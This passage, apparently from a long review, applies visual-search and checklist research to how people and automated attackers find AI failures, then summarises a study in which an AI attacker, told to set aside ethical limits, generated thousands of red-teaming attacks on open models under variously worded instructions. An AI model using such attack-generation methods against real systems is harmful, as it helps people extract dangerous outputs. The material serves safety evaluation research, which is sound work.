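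Displays in the first two experiments never contained more than one target, but a patient can have both pneumonia and a tumour. A third experiment therefore allowed up to two targets per display, and four fifths of all targets were memorised pictures. When a display had only one target, volunteers missed 3.6% of memorised pictures and 36.6% of category members. When it had one of each, they found both 61.6% of the time, almost exactly the product of the two separate detection rates. So finding the memorised picture made people neither more nor less likely to find the other target. Finding one category member seemed to help people find a second. They found both in 57% of displays that contained two, compared with an expected 42%, and Wolfe and colleagues suggest that the first find may have served as a reminder.

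The quitting threshold could explain much of this. People recognise a memorised picture faster than a member of a category. If those quick finds help to set the threshold, searchers will tend to stop before they have compared every object with the broader categories. An AI tester whose list includes both specific and broad hazards might do the same, working at a pace that suits "gives instructions for making this poison" but is too fast for "other privacy harms".

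Part of the difference probably comes from familiarity. The volunteers saw the same three memorised pictures repeatedly, while each category included 50 images, so any one piece of furniture appeared much less often than the rabbit. Each particular failure in a broad category of AI failures also appears less often, so the comparison is still useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a vague name. Rubtsova and Gorbunova (2022), in *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms*, repeated the task with photographs of food and 14 participants, who also found specific items more accurately than members of categories.

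### Targets that nobody mentions

Volunteers in mixed hybrid search know every category they are looking for, but *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) studied what radiologists miss when nobody mentions the target. Fifty radiologists, about half of them still in training, searched chest scans and marked every lung nodule at least 3 mm across. The last scan came from a real patient and also showed enlarged lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm wide, about 30 times the width of the smallest nodules. Afterwards the experimenters asked whether this scan had seemed different, whether the radiologist had noticed any other medical findings, and finally whether it showed signs of breast cancer or enlarged lymph nodes.

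Thirty-three of the 50 (66%) missed the breast mass, and 15 (30%) missed the lymph nodes. The true rates may be higher. Three of the 17 who reported the mass had answered "no" to at least one of the two general questions, so the direct question may have prompted them to say "yes". Counting those three as misses would raise the miss rate for the mass to 72%.

Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something unexpected but fully visible while paying attention to something else. It differs from ending a search early, because a person can look straight at an object and still not notice it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers placed an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last of five lung scans. Twenty of 24 radiologists didn't report it, and eye tracking showed that 12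 of those 20 had looked directly at it. The breast mass was a more realistic test, because radiologists have no reason to look for a gorilla in a lung, but finding tumours is part of their job.

Williams and colleagues then showed the same scan, along with a normal one, to 30 other radiologists to find out whether the abnormalities were simply hard to see. This time only one (3%) missed the breast mass and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes. But these radiologists ticked their answers on a list that named a breast mass and enlarged lymph nodes, alongside lung nodules, pneumonia and a blocked lung artery. Both abnormalities were therefore specifically cued, in the terms used for AI testing, although Williams and colleagues describe the task as a search for a broader range of abnormalities. The second group also didn't have to mark nodules one by one, so the list may not explain the whole improvement,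 and the difference for the lymph nodes was only borderline significant (p = 0.053).

Comparing the two groups therefore shows that naming an easily visible finding can help readers notice it, but not whether the instruction to mark nodules made the first group worse at noticing anything else, because nobody read the scan with a general instruction and no list.

Some of the misses may also fall outside a strict definition of inattentional blindness. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, point out that the scan contained two unmentioned abnormalities, so noticing one could have led a radiologist to look for the other, or to stop looking. The mass was also outside the chest wall, and some radiologists may have missed it because they were looking for nodules inside the wall and had no reason to search outside it. The reason for a miss may matter to a test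 designer, because a tester who never opens part of a log needs different help from one who reads it and misses the failure.

Hults and colleagues also argue that a study no longer tests inattentional blindness if participants have been told to report anything else unusual, because they will reserve some attention for surprises. By this standard, a catch-all checklist entry changes the tester's task even though it names no particular failure, but it may not change the task enough to help.

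### Whether experts do better

Experienced testers may not notice more than inexperienced ones. In the first study by Williams and colleagues, radiologists who missed the mass had about as many years of experience as those who saw it. The data were 3.35 times as likely if experience made no difference as if it did, which is moderate evidence that it made none. Specialists in chest imaging did no better, and neither did people who were good at finding nodules. The evidence was too weak to show whether the number of scans a radiologist reads each week mattered.

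Research on other jobs is mixed. In a simulated traffic stop described by Hults and colleagues, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. The officers' experience may have helped by leading them to expect a gun. Hults and colleagues also cite a combined analysis of 74 samples, which found little sign that people with better working memory or reasoning notice more unexpected objects. So hiring testers who score well on tests of attention probably wouldn't solve the problem.

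People can miss much more when their main task is demanding. In another study in the same review, surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation in which someone had left a swab at the edge of the picture. Of the 34 who only watched, 16 noticed the swab, compared with 3 of the 39 who also had to count the movements of two instruments. Nearly everyone in both groups noticed a stray suture in the middle. A tester who has to fill in a detailed scoring form for each transcript might similarly overlook something peripheral, though nobody in these studies was reading transcripts.

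### From scans to transcripts

There is a little evidence that people overlook unexpected text as well as unexpected objects. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 doctors four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong. For some doctors it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75% of them noted it. For the others it described a normal eye examination, which has no place in a report on a body scan, and only 22% noted it.

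Many AI failures are more like the eye examination, because a chatbot's wrong answers usually come in the same fluent style as its right ones, with nothing as conspicuous as a *Doctor Who* quotation to alert the reader. But 22% is probably too low an estimate of how many doctors noticed the stray sentence. They were looking for signs of illness, and some may have seen a harmless sentence in the wrong place without writing it down. Because they were asked to describe abnormalities, the experiment also may not meet the strict definition of inattentional blindness. Kates and colleagues did not include a group told to look for the stray sentence, although colleagues of theirs who looked for it in a pilot found it easily.

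The time spent on each item is a bigger difference between these experiments and AI testing. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers took less than three seconds per picture and saw 1,400 of them. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day, and Fleck and Mitroff mention a large radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* also reports no effect, even among novices, possibly because the task was too easy. Someone who spends ten minutes on one transcript works more like a radiologist than like the volunteers, and has time to reconsider. The prevalence effect may therefore be weaker in careful reading than in rapid sorting.

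Readers can easily skip parts of a long log. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which more than a third of the cancers that radiologists missed were in areas they had never looked at directly. An agent's log can run to hundreds of pages, and a reader who skims it could easily leave more unexamined than that. A tester who monitors an agent live has no single moment at which to quit, but people also miss rare targets in continuous displays. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, attribute these misses to the threshold an item must reach to trigger a response.

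None of these experiments tested a language model that scores another model's outputs, as the judges in AILuminate do. The results apply where a person reads the transcript or checks a sample of the automated verdicts.

Miss rates from search experiments are hardest to apply to AI testing when people disagree about what counts as a failure. Everyone agrees that a hammer is a tool, so an experimenter can count how many tools a volunteer missed. But people may disagree about whether a chatbot's advice to a worried patient is harmful, and without an agreed answer there is no true miss rate to measure. Rarity may also broaden what people count as a failure. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted ambiguous items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people stretched it to include items they would previously have left out. So if harmful outputs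 become less common, testers who judge borderline cases could start to report more of them as harmful, while testers looking for a clear-cut but rare failure could become more likely to miss it.

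## Whether reminders, broad categories and fuller lists help people find more

People who search for specific pictures and broad categories at the same time miss the category members far more often than the specific pictures, even though they know every category on their list. A test designer could help AI testers with the broad entries on a checklist by reminding them of those entries from time to time, asking about them separately, or requiring an answer for every entry. Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020), in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, tried each remedy on the mixed hybrid search task from 2017 and found that only requiring answers reduced the misses.

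### Reminders

Twelve volunteers memorised three pictures and three categories, then searched displays of 4, 8 or 12 objects. Half the displays contained a target, and one target in five belonged to a memorised category, so category targets appeared in 10% of displays. Nobody told the volunteers what they had missed.

The idea for the reminders came from the 2017 experiments, in which finding one category member seemed to help people find a second. Each volunteer searched three blocks of 300 displays. The reminders appeared in the middle block, on one trial in ten, when the experimenters drew a red box around one object and asked only whether it was a target. Two thirds of the boxed objects were category members. Volunteers missed about 30% of category members in ordinary searches, and the reminders made no reliable difference to that rate. A Bayesian analysis favoured no difference between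 blocks by about five to one.

A reminder about furniture may not help people find a plant, and with three categories, the latest reminder matched the next category member to appear only a third of the time. Nartker and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with one picture and one category, so that every reminder concerned the right category. Participants still missed 26% of category members, and the reminders again didn't help.

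Forgetting can't explain many of these misses, since the second group had only two things to remember. When the red box marked an object in the first experiment, volunteers missed only 2% of category members and never raised a false alarm, so difficulty recognising category members can't explain the misses either. Volunteers knew a chair was furniture, but in an ordinary search they either didn't look at the chair or moved on before classifying it.

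### A separate question

In the next experiment, twelve volunteers answered two questions about each display. They first said whether it contained any of the memorised pictures. Then, with the display still on the screen, they said whether it contained any category member. A radiologist does something similar by asking whether a scan shows pneumonia and then whether it shows anything else.

These volunteers missed 7% of the pictures and 35% of the category members, which is no better than the 30% in the first experiment. (A programming error gave everyone the same three categories, but the miss rates for animals, cars and hats did not differ reliably, so the error probably doesn't matter.)

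Response times help explain why the extra question achieved so little. Nartker and colleagues measured how much longer people took for each additional object on the screen. People who have to search take longer when there are more objects, while people who have already found the target can answer at about the same speed however many there are.

| Answer | Extra time per object |
|---|---|
| Correct "yes" to the question about pictures | 74 milliseconds |
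| "No" to the question about pictures | 173 to 199 milliseconds |
| Correct "yes" to the question about categories | 11 milliseconds |
| "No" to the question about categories | about 50 to 115 milliseconds |

Eleven milliseconds per object is too short for a fresh search, so most volunteers who reported a category member must have found it while looking for the pictures and reported it only when asked. Those who had not already found one searched again, but much faster than before. On average, volunteers took a little over two seconds to answer about the pictures and about one more second to answer about the categories.

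People searched most carefully the second time if they had already found a memorised picture, possibly because finding it had ended the first search early and left some objects unexamined. When they had found nothing, they seem to have felt that they had already looked.

A form that ends with "did you notice anything else?" could have the same weakness in AI testing. A tester who has just checked a transcript for six listed hazards might do no more than report what else they happened to see and skim the text once more. Asking the broad question first might work better. Some clinicians told Nartker and colleagues that they like to look at an image with no particular task in mind before they read why the patient came in. Nartker and colleagues suggest an experiment on this but did not run one.

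### A compulsory answer for every entry

In the last experiment, the six targets appeared in a list beside the display, and volunteers had to click "yes" or "no" for each before submitting their answers. The 11 volunteers in the analysis missed about 18% of category members, compared with 30% and 35% in the earlier experiments. The list may not explain the whole drop, because category members also appeared on 18% of displays instead of 10%, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common.

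The checklist probably did help, but by less than the drop from 30% suggests. In the 2017 study, volunteers without a checklist missed 23% of category members even when these appeared on 25% of displays, so more common targets probably don't explain the whole improvement. The groups were small, though.

A miss rate of 18% is still high, because to miss an item people had to click "no" beside the name of its category while the item was on the screen. Requiring an answer makes people consider each entry, but some evidently answer without searching properly.

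The checklist was also slower, taking about 8.5 seconds per display compared with a little over three for the two questions. Each entry on the list took about 0.87 seconds to answer. Whether the extra time is well spent depends on how rare and how serious the target is. A rough and probably generous calculation assumes that the checklist adds 5.5 seconds per display and cuts misses from 30% to 18%. Each extra find then takes a little over four minutes of added work if 18% of displays contain a category member, and nearly 13 hours if one in 1,000 does. Thirteen hours is worth spending to find a chatbot that helps people build weapons, but not to find a minor lapse in tone.

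It is hard to say how the added time would change with longer material. A few seconds of clicking adds almost nothing to the ten minutes it might take to read a transcript, but a tester who rereads the transcript for every entry would need hours. Nartker and colleagues expect the added time in radiology to fall between these extremes. They also doubt that doctors would tolerate giving a separate answer for every possible abnormality in a lung or an abdomen, and the list of things a chatbot could do wrong is even longer.

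### Three general questions for radiologists

A short checklist of general questions would avoid the problem of length. Lavender and Greer (2024) tested one in *Inattentional blindness in radiology* with 32 radiologists at cancer centres in Guangzhou, most of them still in training. They marked lung nodules on the seven scans Williams and colleagues had used, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and enlarged lymph nodes. After each scan, 18 radiologists answered three yes-or-no questions on a smartphone: whether they had kept to their primary and secondary search patterns, whether they had remembered to check their blind spots, and whether they were satisfied with their searching. The other 14 had no checklist.

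None of these questions mentions the breast, the lymph nodes, or even the possibility of findings other than nodules. The missed findings were therefore not on the checklist, and the trial tested a reminder to search well rather than a list of things to find.

| | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Did not report the breast mass | 78% | 79% |
| Noticed the enlarged lymph nodes | 58% | 50% |
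| Lung nodules found | 55% | 62% |
| Average time for the task | 22.8 minutes | 22.2 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but Lavender and Greer recruited only a quarter of the 128 participants they had calculated they needed to detect a medium-sized effect. With groups this small, the checklist could have raised or lowered detection of the mass by almost 30 percentage points and still produced these results. The group with the checklist also found slightly fewer nodules, which is consistent with Lavender and Greer's suggestion that the checklist competed for the radiologists' attention.

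After the last scan, all 18 radiologists answered on the checklist that they had kept to their search patterns, 16 that they had checked their blind spots, and 17 that they were satisfied with their search. Fourteen did not report a tumour 9 cm wide, so at least 13 of them had said they were satisfied. A question about blind spots can't help people find what they have missed if they don't know where their blind spots are. Few of the radiologists seem to have gone back to look again, since answering the questions seven times added well under a minute on average.

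### Lists that contain the answer and lists that don't

Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011), in *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, distinguish general checklists, which remind doctors of steps such as pausing to reflect, from lists of possible causes for a particular complaint. Lavender and Greer tested a general checklist. A list of possible causes can help much more than a general checklist, but perhaps only with the causes it names.

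Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) compared these approaches directly in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*. Ninety medical students each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, choosing from 30 tests such as an X-ray or a recording of heart sounds. One group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group also had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The remaining students did the same with a list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list included the right diagnosis for half of their patients, and the experimenters warned them that it might be missing.

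| What the students had | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt or list | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt to write down alternatives | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Prompt, and a list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| Prompt, and a list without the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

The general prompt made little difference, and the list greatly improved accuracy when it included the right diagnosis. The trial also comes close to testing whether an incomplete checklist makes people worse at finding what it omits. After adjusting for case difficulty, Kämmer and colleagues estimated that students with an incomplete list were 3 percentage points less accurate than those with no prompt or list. The confidence interval ran from 15 points less accurate to 9 points more, so the incomplete list may not have reduced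 accuracy at all.

The students who had the prompt but no list are arguably a better comparison, because they also had to write down alternatives. The estimated gap between them and students with an incomplete list is about 7 points, but this could still easily be chance because only 29 students used a list. If the loss is real, it probably happened when students chose between diagnoses, because the incomplete list hardly stopped anyone from thinking of the right one. The right diagnosis appeared among the written alternatives of 66% of students with an incomplete list and 69% of those with only the prompt.

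The effect on confidence is clearer. Students with an incomplete list were about 10 points more confident than those with no prompt or list, although they were no more accurate. A safety team that has worked through a long checklist might likewise be overconfident in its conclusions.

Two studies of medical images also support naming the target. Hults and colleagues describe an analysis of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing routine readings had missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists whose instructions named that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. However, every scan in this set contained a lesion, so lesions were also far more common than in routine work.

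Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, gave 20 students a checklist for chest X-rays and compared them with 20 who had none. The checklist listed common pitfalls and often-missed diagnoses under headings that ran from the heart and ribs to the lungs. On images with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of them, and those without it found 41.9%. On the three images with only one abnormality, the difference was negligible (27.5% against 25%). Seven of the 20 checklist users complained that it was incomplete. They worried about the effect that Kämmer and colleagues tested, in which a student who reads "rib fractures", for example, might forget other diseases of the ribs.

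### Ten sources of energy

Broad categories have done better where people use them to think of hazards in advance. Alex Albert, Matthew Hallowell and colleagues ran field trials with construction crews, which the Construction Industry Institute's *Strategies for Improving Hazard Recognition* (2013) describes in detail. Crews meet before each job to discuss what could go wrong, and the researchers taught them to go through ten sources of energy that can injure people: gravity, motion, mechanical, electrical, pressure, temperature, chemical, biological, radiation and sound. Gravity, for example, covers falling objects, collapsing roofs and people who trip.

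The researchers built the ten sources into three tools: a guide for rating and improving safety meetings, a video game set on a virtual building site, and a magnetic board on which crews displayed hazards. Six crews at two sites tried each tool. *Empirical measurement and improvement of hazard recognition skill* (2017) reports that the whole series involved 103 workers and more than 3,000 hours of observation.

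For each four-hour work period, two safety managers and a researcher recorded the hazards that the crew encountered. The score was the share of these hazards that the crew had identified beforehand. All three crews at a site began without the tool. After six work periods one crew received it, and the others followed at intervals of two periods. This allowed each crew's scores to be compared before and after it received the tool, and also with those of crews still waiting. If scores rise only when each crew receives the tool, a change across the site, such as the weather or a new manager, is an unlikely explanation.

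| Tool | Hazards identified before | Hazards identified after | Smallest and largest gain for a crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety meeting guide | 39% | 64% | 15 and 38 points |
| Virtual building site | 44% | 74% | 20 and 44 points |
| Magnetic board, before work began | 52% | 76% | 19 and 29 points |

The percentages are simple averages across the six crews, while the journal articles use slightly different averages. *Enhancing Construction Hazard Recognition and Communication with Energy-Based Cognitive Mnemonics* (Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner, 2013) reports a weighted gain of 31 points for the meeting guide. *Experimental field testing of a real-time construction hazard identification and transmission technique* (Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner, 2014) reports a rise from 54% to 77% for the board.

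All 18 crews improved, so the tools almost certainly worked. It is less clear how much the ten energy-source categories contributed, because no crew received the tools' other features without them. The meeting guide also encouraged supervisors to ask every worker for ideas, and the game gave immediate feedback on missed hazards. The researchers who recorded the hazards presumably knew which crews had a tool, and this could have influenced what they counted.

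### A grid for testing language software

An experiment with software testers separates the effect of categories more cleanly. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). The method uses a grid with capabilities, such as handling negation or names, on one side and types of test on the other. One type changes something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a person's name. The software tested was far weaker than current chatbots, but the testers faced a similar problem in deciding which inputs to try.

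In a two-hour session that included instructions, eighteen people with experience with language software tested a program that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. The researchers told everyone to write tests for different capabilities. Six people got no further help, six got short descriptions of the capabilities, and six got both the descriptions and a tool that generated many test sentences from a template.

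| Average per person | No further help | Descriptions | Descriptions and tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the descriptions alone, a list of broad categories. The groups were small, and participants judged for themselves how serious each bug was. The researchers did not count bugs outside the listed capabilities, so the study can't show whether the list led people away from those bugs. But people with no list tested only about three capabilities, so they were not exploring widely either.

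### Thinking of a failure and noticing one

These results suggest that a category can help people think of hazards while doing little to help them notice one during a search. A worker who reads "pressure" before starting a job has time to ask what is under pressure, and may remember a gas cylinder. A tester who reads "negation" can write a question with "not" in it. A program can then compare the software's answer with the expected one, so the tester hardly needs to notice anything. A volunteer searching a crowded display has to compare each object with the category in a fraction of a second, while also looking for pictures that are easier to recognise. Reminding the volunteer to look for furniture doesn't help, because they already know to do that.

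In an AI test, a broad entry such as "privacy" would then be more useful for deciding which prompts to write than for reading the answers.

Two findings complicate this account. Nartker and colleagues reduced misses by making people answer for each category, so categories can help people notice things under some conditions. The construction crews also identified between 23 and 52 percentage points more of the hazards in photographs after receiving the tools. That task involves looking as well as thinking, but nobody asked the crews to search for something else at the same time, and no crew was tested twice without receiving a tool in between.

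Perhaps categories help more when people consider each one separately. Crews that go through ten energy sources do this as a matter of course, as do testers who work along a grid. People who keep three categories in mind during a single search don't, and neither a reminder nor a combined question about all the categories makes them do so. If this explanation is right, testers could notice more by reading a transcript once for each broad entry, and the main obstacle would be time. If categories simply do little to help people notice things, the extra readings would achieve little. None of these researchers gave people the same categories for both tasks, so the evidence doesn't settle which explanation is better.

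The results with the magnetic board do not show whether it helped crews notice more hazards during work. Crews could add hazards to the board after work had begun, and they identified about 6% more of the hazards this way. But the researchers did not measure how many they noticed during work before they had the board, and workers presumably always notice a few.

Even when people consider each category separately, it reminds them only of the hazards it covers. Fatigue injures construction workers, but it isn't a release of energy, so a crew could discuss all ten energy sources without thinking of it.

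### False alarms

A checklist can reduce misses by making people better at finding targets, or by making them readier to say "yes", in which case they will also report more things that aren't there. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to count false alarms, but most of these studies provide little information about them.

Nartker and colleagues do not report the false alarm rate in the checklist experiment, meaning how often people clicked "yes" when the target was absent. In the construction trials, crews were not penalized for naming hazards that never arose, so a crew that named every possible hazard would have scored 100%. Lavender and Greer counted extra marks on the scans, and the checklist group made more of them on five of the seven scans, though not significantly more. Some of those marks were duplicates or nodules too small to count, rather than mistakes. Kok and colleagues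 included two normal X-rays. Students with the checklist correctly called them normal 37.5% of the time, and students without it did so 32.5% of the time. This doesn't suggest that the checklist caused extra false alarms, but two images are too few to rule them out.

False alarms become more common as a list gets longer, because each entry is another chance to make one. Suppose a tester wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of the entries that don't apply, and that these mistakes are independent. With six entries, about 6% of harmless transcripts would receive at least one false report. With 100 entries, about 63% would. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a real failure, someone using the 100-entry list would have to check more than 600 falsely reported transcripts for each one with a real failure.

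## How the wording of red-teaming instructions changes what is found

Software testers in the CheckList experiment found more bugs when they had short descriptions of what to test. Red-teaming instructions also steer testers towards some inputs and away from others, so whoever writes them has to decide how narrowly to describe the target. To study how much this choice matters, Feffer and colleagues reviewed the instructions from past exercises, had a language model rewrite five of them in nine ways each, and had an AI attacker follow every version.

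### What the instructions contain

The review covers 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human red teamers and 190 automated. Feffer and colleagues identified thirteen dimensions on which the instructions differ. Four are how specific the domain is, how long the text is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. Most of the other nine concern the exercise itself, such as the testers' expertise, time limit and pay, and the method for judging the results.

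Red-teaming exercises vary widely in the specificity and length of their instructions and in the time allowed. To collect the 38,961 attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic asked crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", while other organisers name one risk and list its subcategories. Instructions for automated attackers range from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and human exercises last from 30 minutes to two weeks. Two exercises can therefore test the same system for the same class of harm with very different instructions, which makes their results hard to compare.

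Organisers also tell human testers what not to do, such as deleting data. Programs, by contrast, are often told to disregard ethical limits, because a model with safety training might otherwise refuse to attack.

An appendix to the review sorts 26 of the human exercises by target. Twenty-one aimed at specific categories of harm, and five were open-ended. So people who red-team an AI system usually have a list of some kind, and nobody has told them to look for failures outside it. However, the review relies on public reports, and some organisations withhold their instructions or never describe them.

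### Forty-five versions of the same request

For the simulation, Feffer and colleagues chose five real sets of instructions, all written for people. The sets came from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three domains of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) and three levels of specificity.

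Instructions at the low level named only the domain (for example, physical harm). Those at the medium level named a subdomain (loss of life), and those at the high level added an example (a request for help making a particular poison). The low and medium levels therefore cue a category of failure, while the high level cues a specific failure.

An attacker model wrote 100 prompts from each of the 45 sets of instructions, and an automated method then revised the prompts to make them more effective. Running them against five openly available models made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced valid data. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeeded.

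### Vague and specific targets

| Domain | Low specificity | Medium specificity | High specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, attacks succeeded most often with the vaguest instructions and least often with the intermediate ones. The success rate rose again with the most specific instructions, but only because of attacks in the psychological harm domain. The rates for the other two domains kept falling. Feffer and colleagues suggest that specific instructions focus the attacker's search, which helps unless the target is heavily guarded or too narrow.

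The averages hide a lot of variation among the five target models. For autonomy, the success rate fell steadily as specificity increased in two models, but was highest at the medium level in the other three. For physical harm, no model shows the steady decline seen in the average, and in Mistral Small the rate rose from 11.5% to 15.7%. The dip for psychological harm is the only average pattern that appears in all five models, though in one it is just 0.1 percentage points.

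The levels also differ in subject, which makes the effect of specificity hard to isolate. Autonomy meant people's ability to make decisions and control their identity and work at the low level, copyright and other intellectual property at the medium level, and, in the example at the high level, a long passage from a novel. Each domain had only one subdomain and one example. If attacks on autonomy succeeded less often at the high level, that passage may have been hard to extract, and another example might have given the opposite result.

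The statistical test doesn't solve this problem. It gives p < 0.001 for specificity, but it treats more than 20,000 attacks as independent evidence when they cover only nine combinations of domain and level. More attacks on the same nine combinations would lower the p-value without showing whether the pattern holds for others.

### Length, examples and definitions

Instruction length had the strongest statistical association with attack success. Attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time with short instructions, 14.9% with medium-length ones, and 19.2% with long ones. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows and long ones supply useful context, while medium-length ones restrict the attacker without giving it enough context to compensate.

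Instructions with examples did better than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), but instructions that defined harm did worse than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). Examples give the attacker something to imitate. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a definition may trigger a refusal because it draws a boundary around what counts as harmful.

These comparisons are weaker than the comparison of specificity, because the examples and definitions came with the original templates rather than being added or removed for the comparison.

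| Source of the template | Words in the original | Examples | Definition of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | 73 | No | No |
| Meta | 138 | No | Yes |
| Gray Swan | 159 | No | No |
| Anthropic | 169 | Yes | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | 373 | Yes | Yes |

The results for examples and for definitions therefore each compare two templates with three others. One unusually effective template could produce both results. Suppose 29% of attacks based on Anthropic's template succeeded, and 14.4% of those based on each of the other four, whatever it contained. The average success rate would then be 21.7% with examples and 14.4% without, exactly as reported. It would be 14.4% with definitions and 19.3% without, close to the reported figures. The rates for individual templates are invented, but they show how little five templates can reveal about the effects of two features.

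The label "no definition" is also unreliable. The prompt that asked the language model to rewrite a template always included a definition of the harm, and the model sometimes copied it into the result. Published samples based on the KAIST and Anthropic templates contain the definition of copyright harm almost word for word, although the analysis counts both templates as having no definition.

Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with an unnamed frontier model (one of the most capable available). When this model rewrote the instructions and carried out the attacks, specificity and length still predicted success, but examples (p = 0.083) and definitions (p = 0.182) no longer had a significant effect in the main test. Both became significant once Feffer and colleagues removed the allowance for differences between templates. They removed it because it overlapped with the two features, but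 without it, the effect of one good template could be mistaken for an effect of examples.

Length had no detectable effect when the target was the frontier model (p = 0.328), although it was the strongest predictor for the open models. This may be because so few attacks on the frontier model succeeded.

### How much the instructions matter

Feffer and colleagues compared these influences using a mixed model, a form of regression. It estimates how specificity, length, examples and definitions each change the odds that an attack succeeds. It also gives each target model, domain and template its own baseline, because some make attacks easier than others. The further apart the baselines for the target models are, the more the choice of target affects the odds of success.

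A typical difference between target models (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, compared with 1.24 for domains and 1.16 for templates. Such a difference would raise the overall success rate from about 17% to about 21% for models and just over 20% for domains. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the system under test.

This conclusion depends heavily on which systems Feffer and colleagues tested. The five open models had similar baselines, but adding the frontier model as a sixth target raised the standard deviation for target models from 0.273 to 1.742, and the multiplier from 1.31 to about 5.7. Unless the differences between domains grew just as much, the choice of model then mattered far more than the choice of domain. A company comparing its new model with a much weaker one would probably see the difference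 whatever the instructions. If the two models were similar, it could easily mistake the effect of different wording for a difference in safety.

### Success is not coverage

Feffer and colleagues write that "coverage is largely a design decision, not a discovery". This is plausible, but an attack success rate doesn't measure coverage. They add that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that testers weren't told to look for, which is sound even without the simulation.

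Suppose that under one set of instructions, 90 of 500 attacks succeed and all 90 expose the same weakness, while under another, 75 of 500 succeed and expose 12 different weaknesses. The first set has a higher success rate (18% versus 15%), but the second gives the developer far more to fix. Feffer and colleagues did not count different failures, so the simulation can't show which wording finds more of them.

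A lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean a narrower search, either. For the largest open model, GLM-5.2, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% at the low level to 5.3% at the high level, which Feffer and colleagues attribute to refusals. The attacker may have searched just as well but run into the model's safeguards against lethal requests. Vague instructions also led to some milder requests, including one for a story about vandalism, which a model might well grant more readily. The same threshold for success applies to harms of very different severity, so a higher success rate could reflect a larger number of trivial failures.

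Some of the attacker's prompts did not test the hazard they were meant to test, and answering them seems harmless. Under instructions about autonomy, one initial prompt asked for an explanation of climate change and another for a coffee-shop logo. A revised prompt on copyright asked for an original video game in the style of a well-known one and specified that it shouldn't be a direct copy.

Other stray prompts could have exposed real failures outside the named target. Instructions about copyright led the attacker to ask how to make an illegal drug. The judge had to decide whether a response answered the prompt and broke ethical, legal or safety guidelines, so a helpful answer about the drug could count as a successful copyright attack. Feffer and colleagues plan to share the attacks with researchers on request. Sorting the successful ones by type of harm would show how many exposed failures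 outside the named target, and which instructions produced them.

A single judge model scored everything, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that another judge could have produced quite different rates. They use the success rate to show where results differ, not to judge any set of instructions. Their recommendation, which doesn't depend on the exact rates, is to publish the instructions along with the results, or to describe them on the thirteen dimensions if the text is too dangerous to release. A report of few failures is much easier to interpret when readers know what the testers were looking for.

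### Instructions for people

No people took part in the simulation, although all five templates were meant for people. A person who reads "physical harm" might think of a product they know or an accident they had, and a person bored by a narrow brief might ignore it. Feffer and colleagues note that little earlier research has examined how task wording affects crowdworkers who probe AI systems, and hope the simulation will encourage studies with people.

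The closest comparison is *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google study that asked 225 people to attack a chatbot and collected 8,360 dialogues. A program wrote a different brief for each attempt by combining up to five elements at random: the safety rule to break, how aggressively to attack, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the red teamer's choice and, for some rules, a demographic group to target. The briefs were meant to keep people from concentrating on familiar or easy attacks, as they may do when an open brief lets them choose.

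Weidinger and colleagues compared samples of these dialogues with samples from two exercises that had more open briefs, Anthropic's and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. They also included real conversations that users had flagged because the chatbot behaved badly. A program grouped all the dialogues by meaning into 20 clusters, which reviewers then labelled. The table gives the share of each sample that falls under selected themes, calculated from the published counts.

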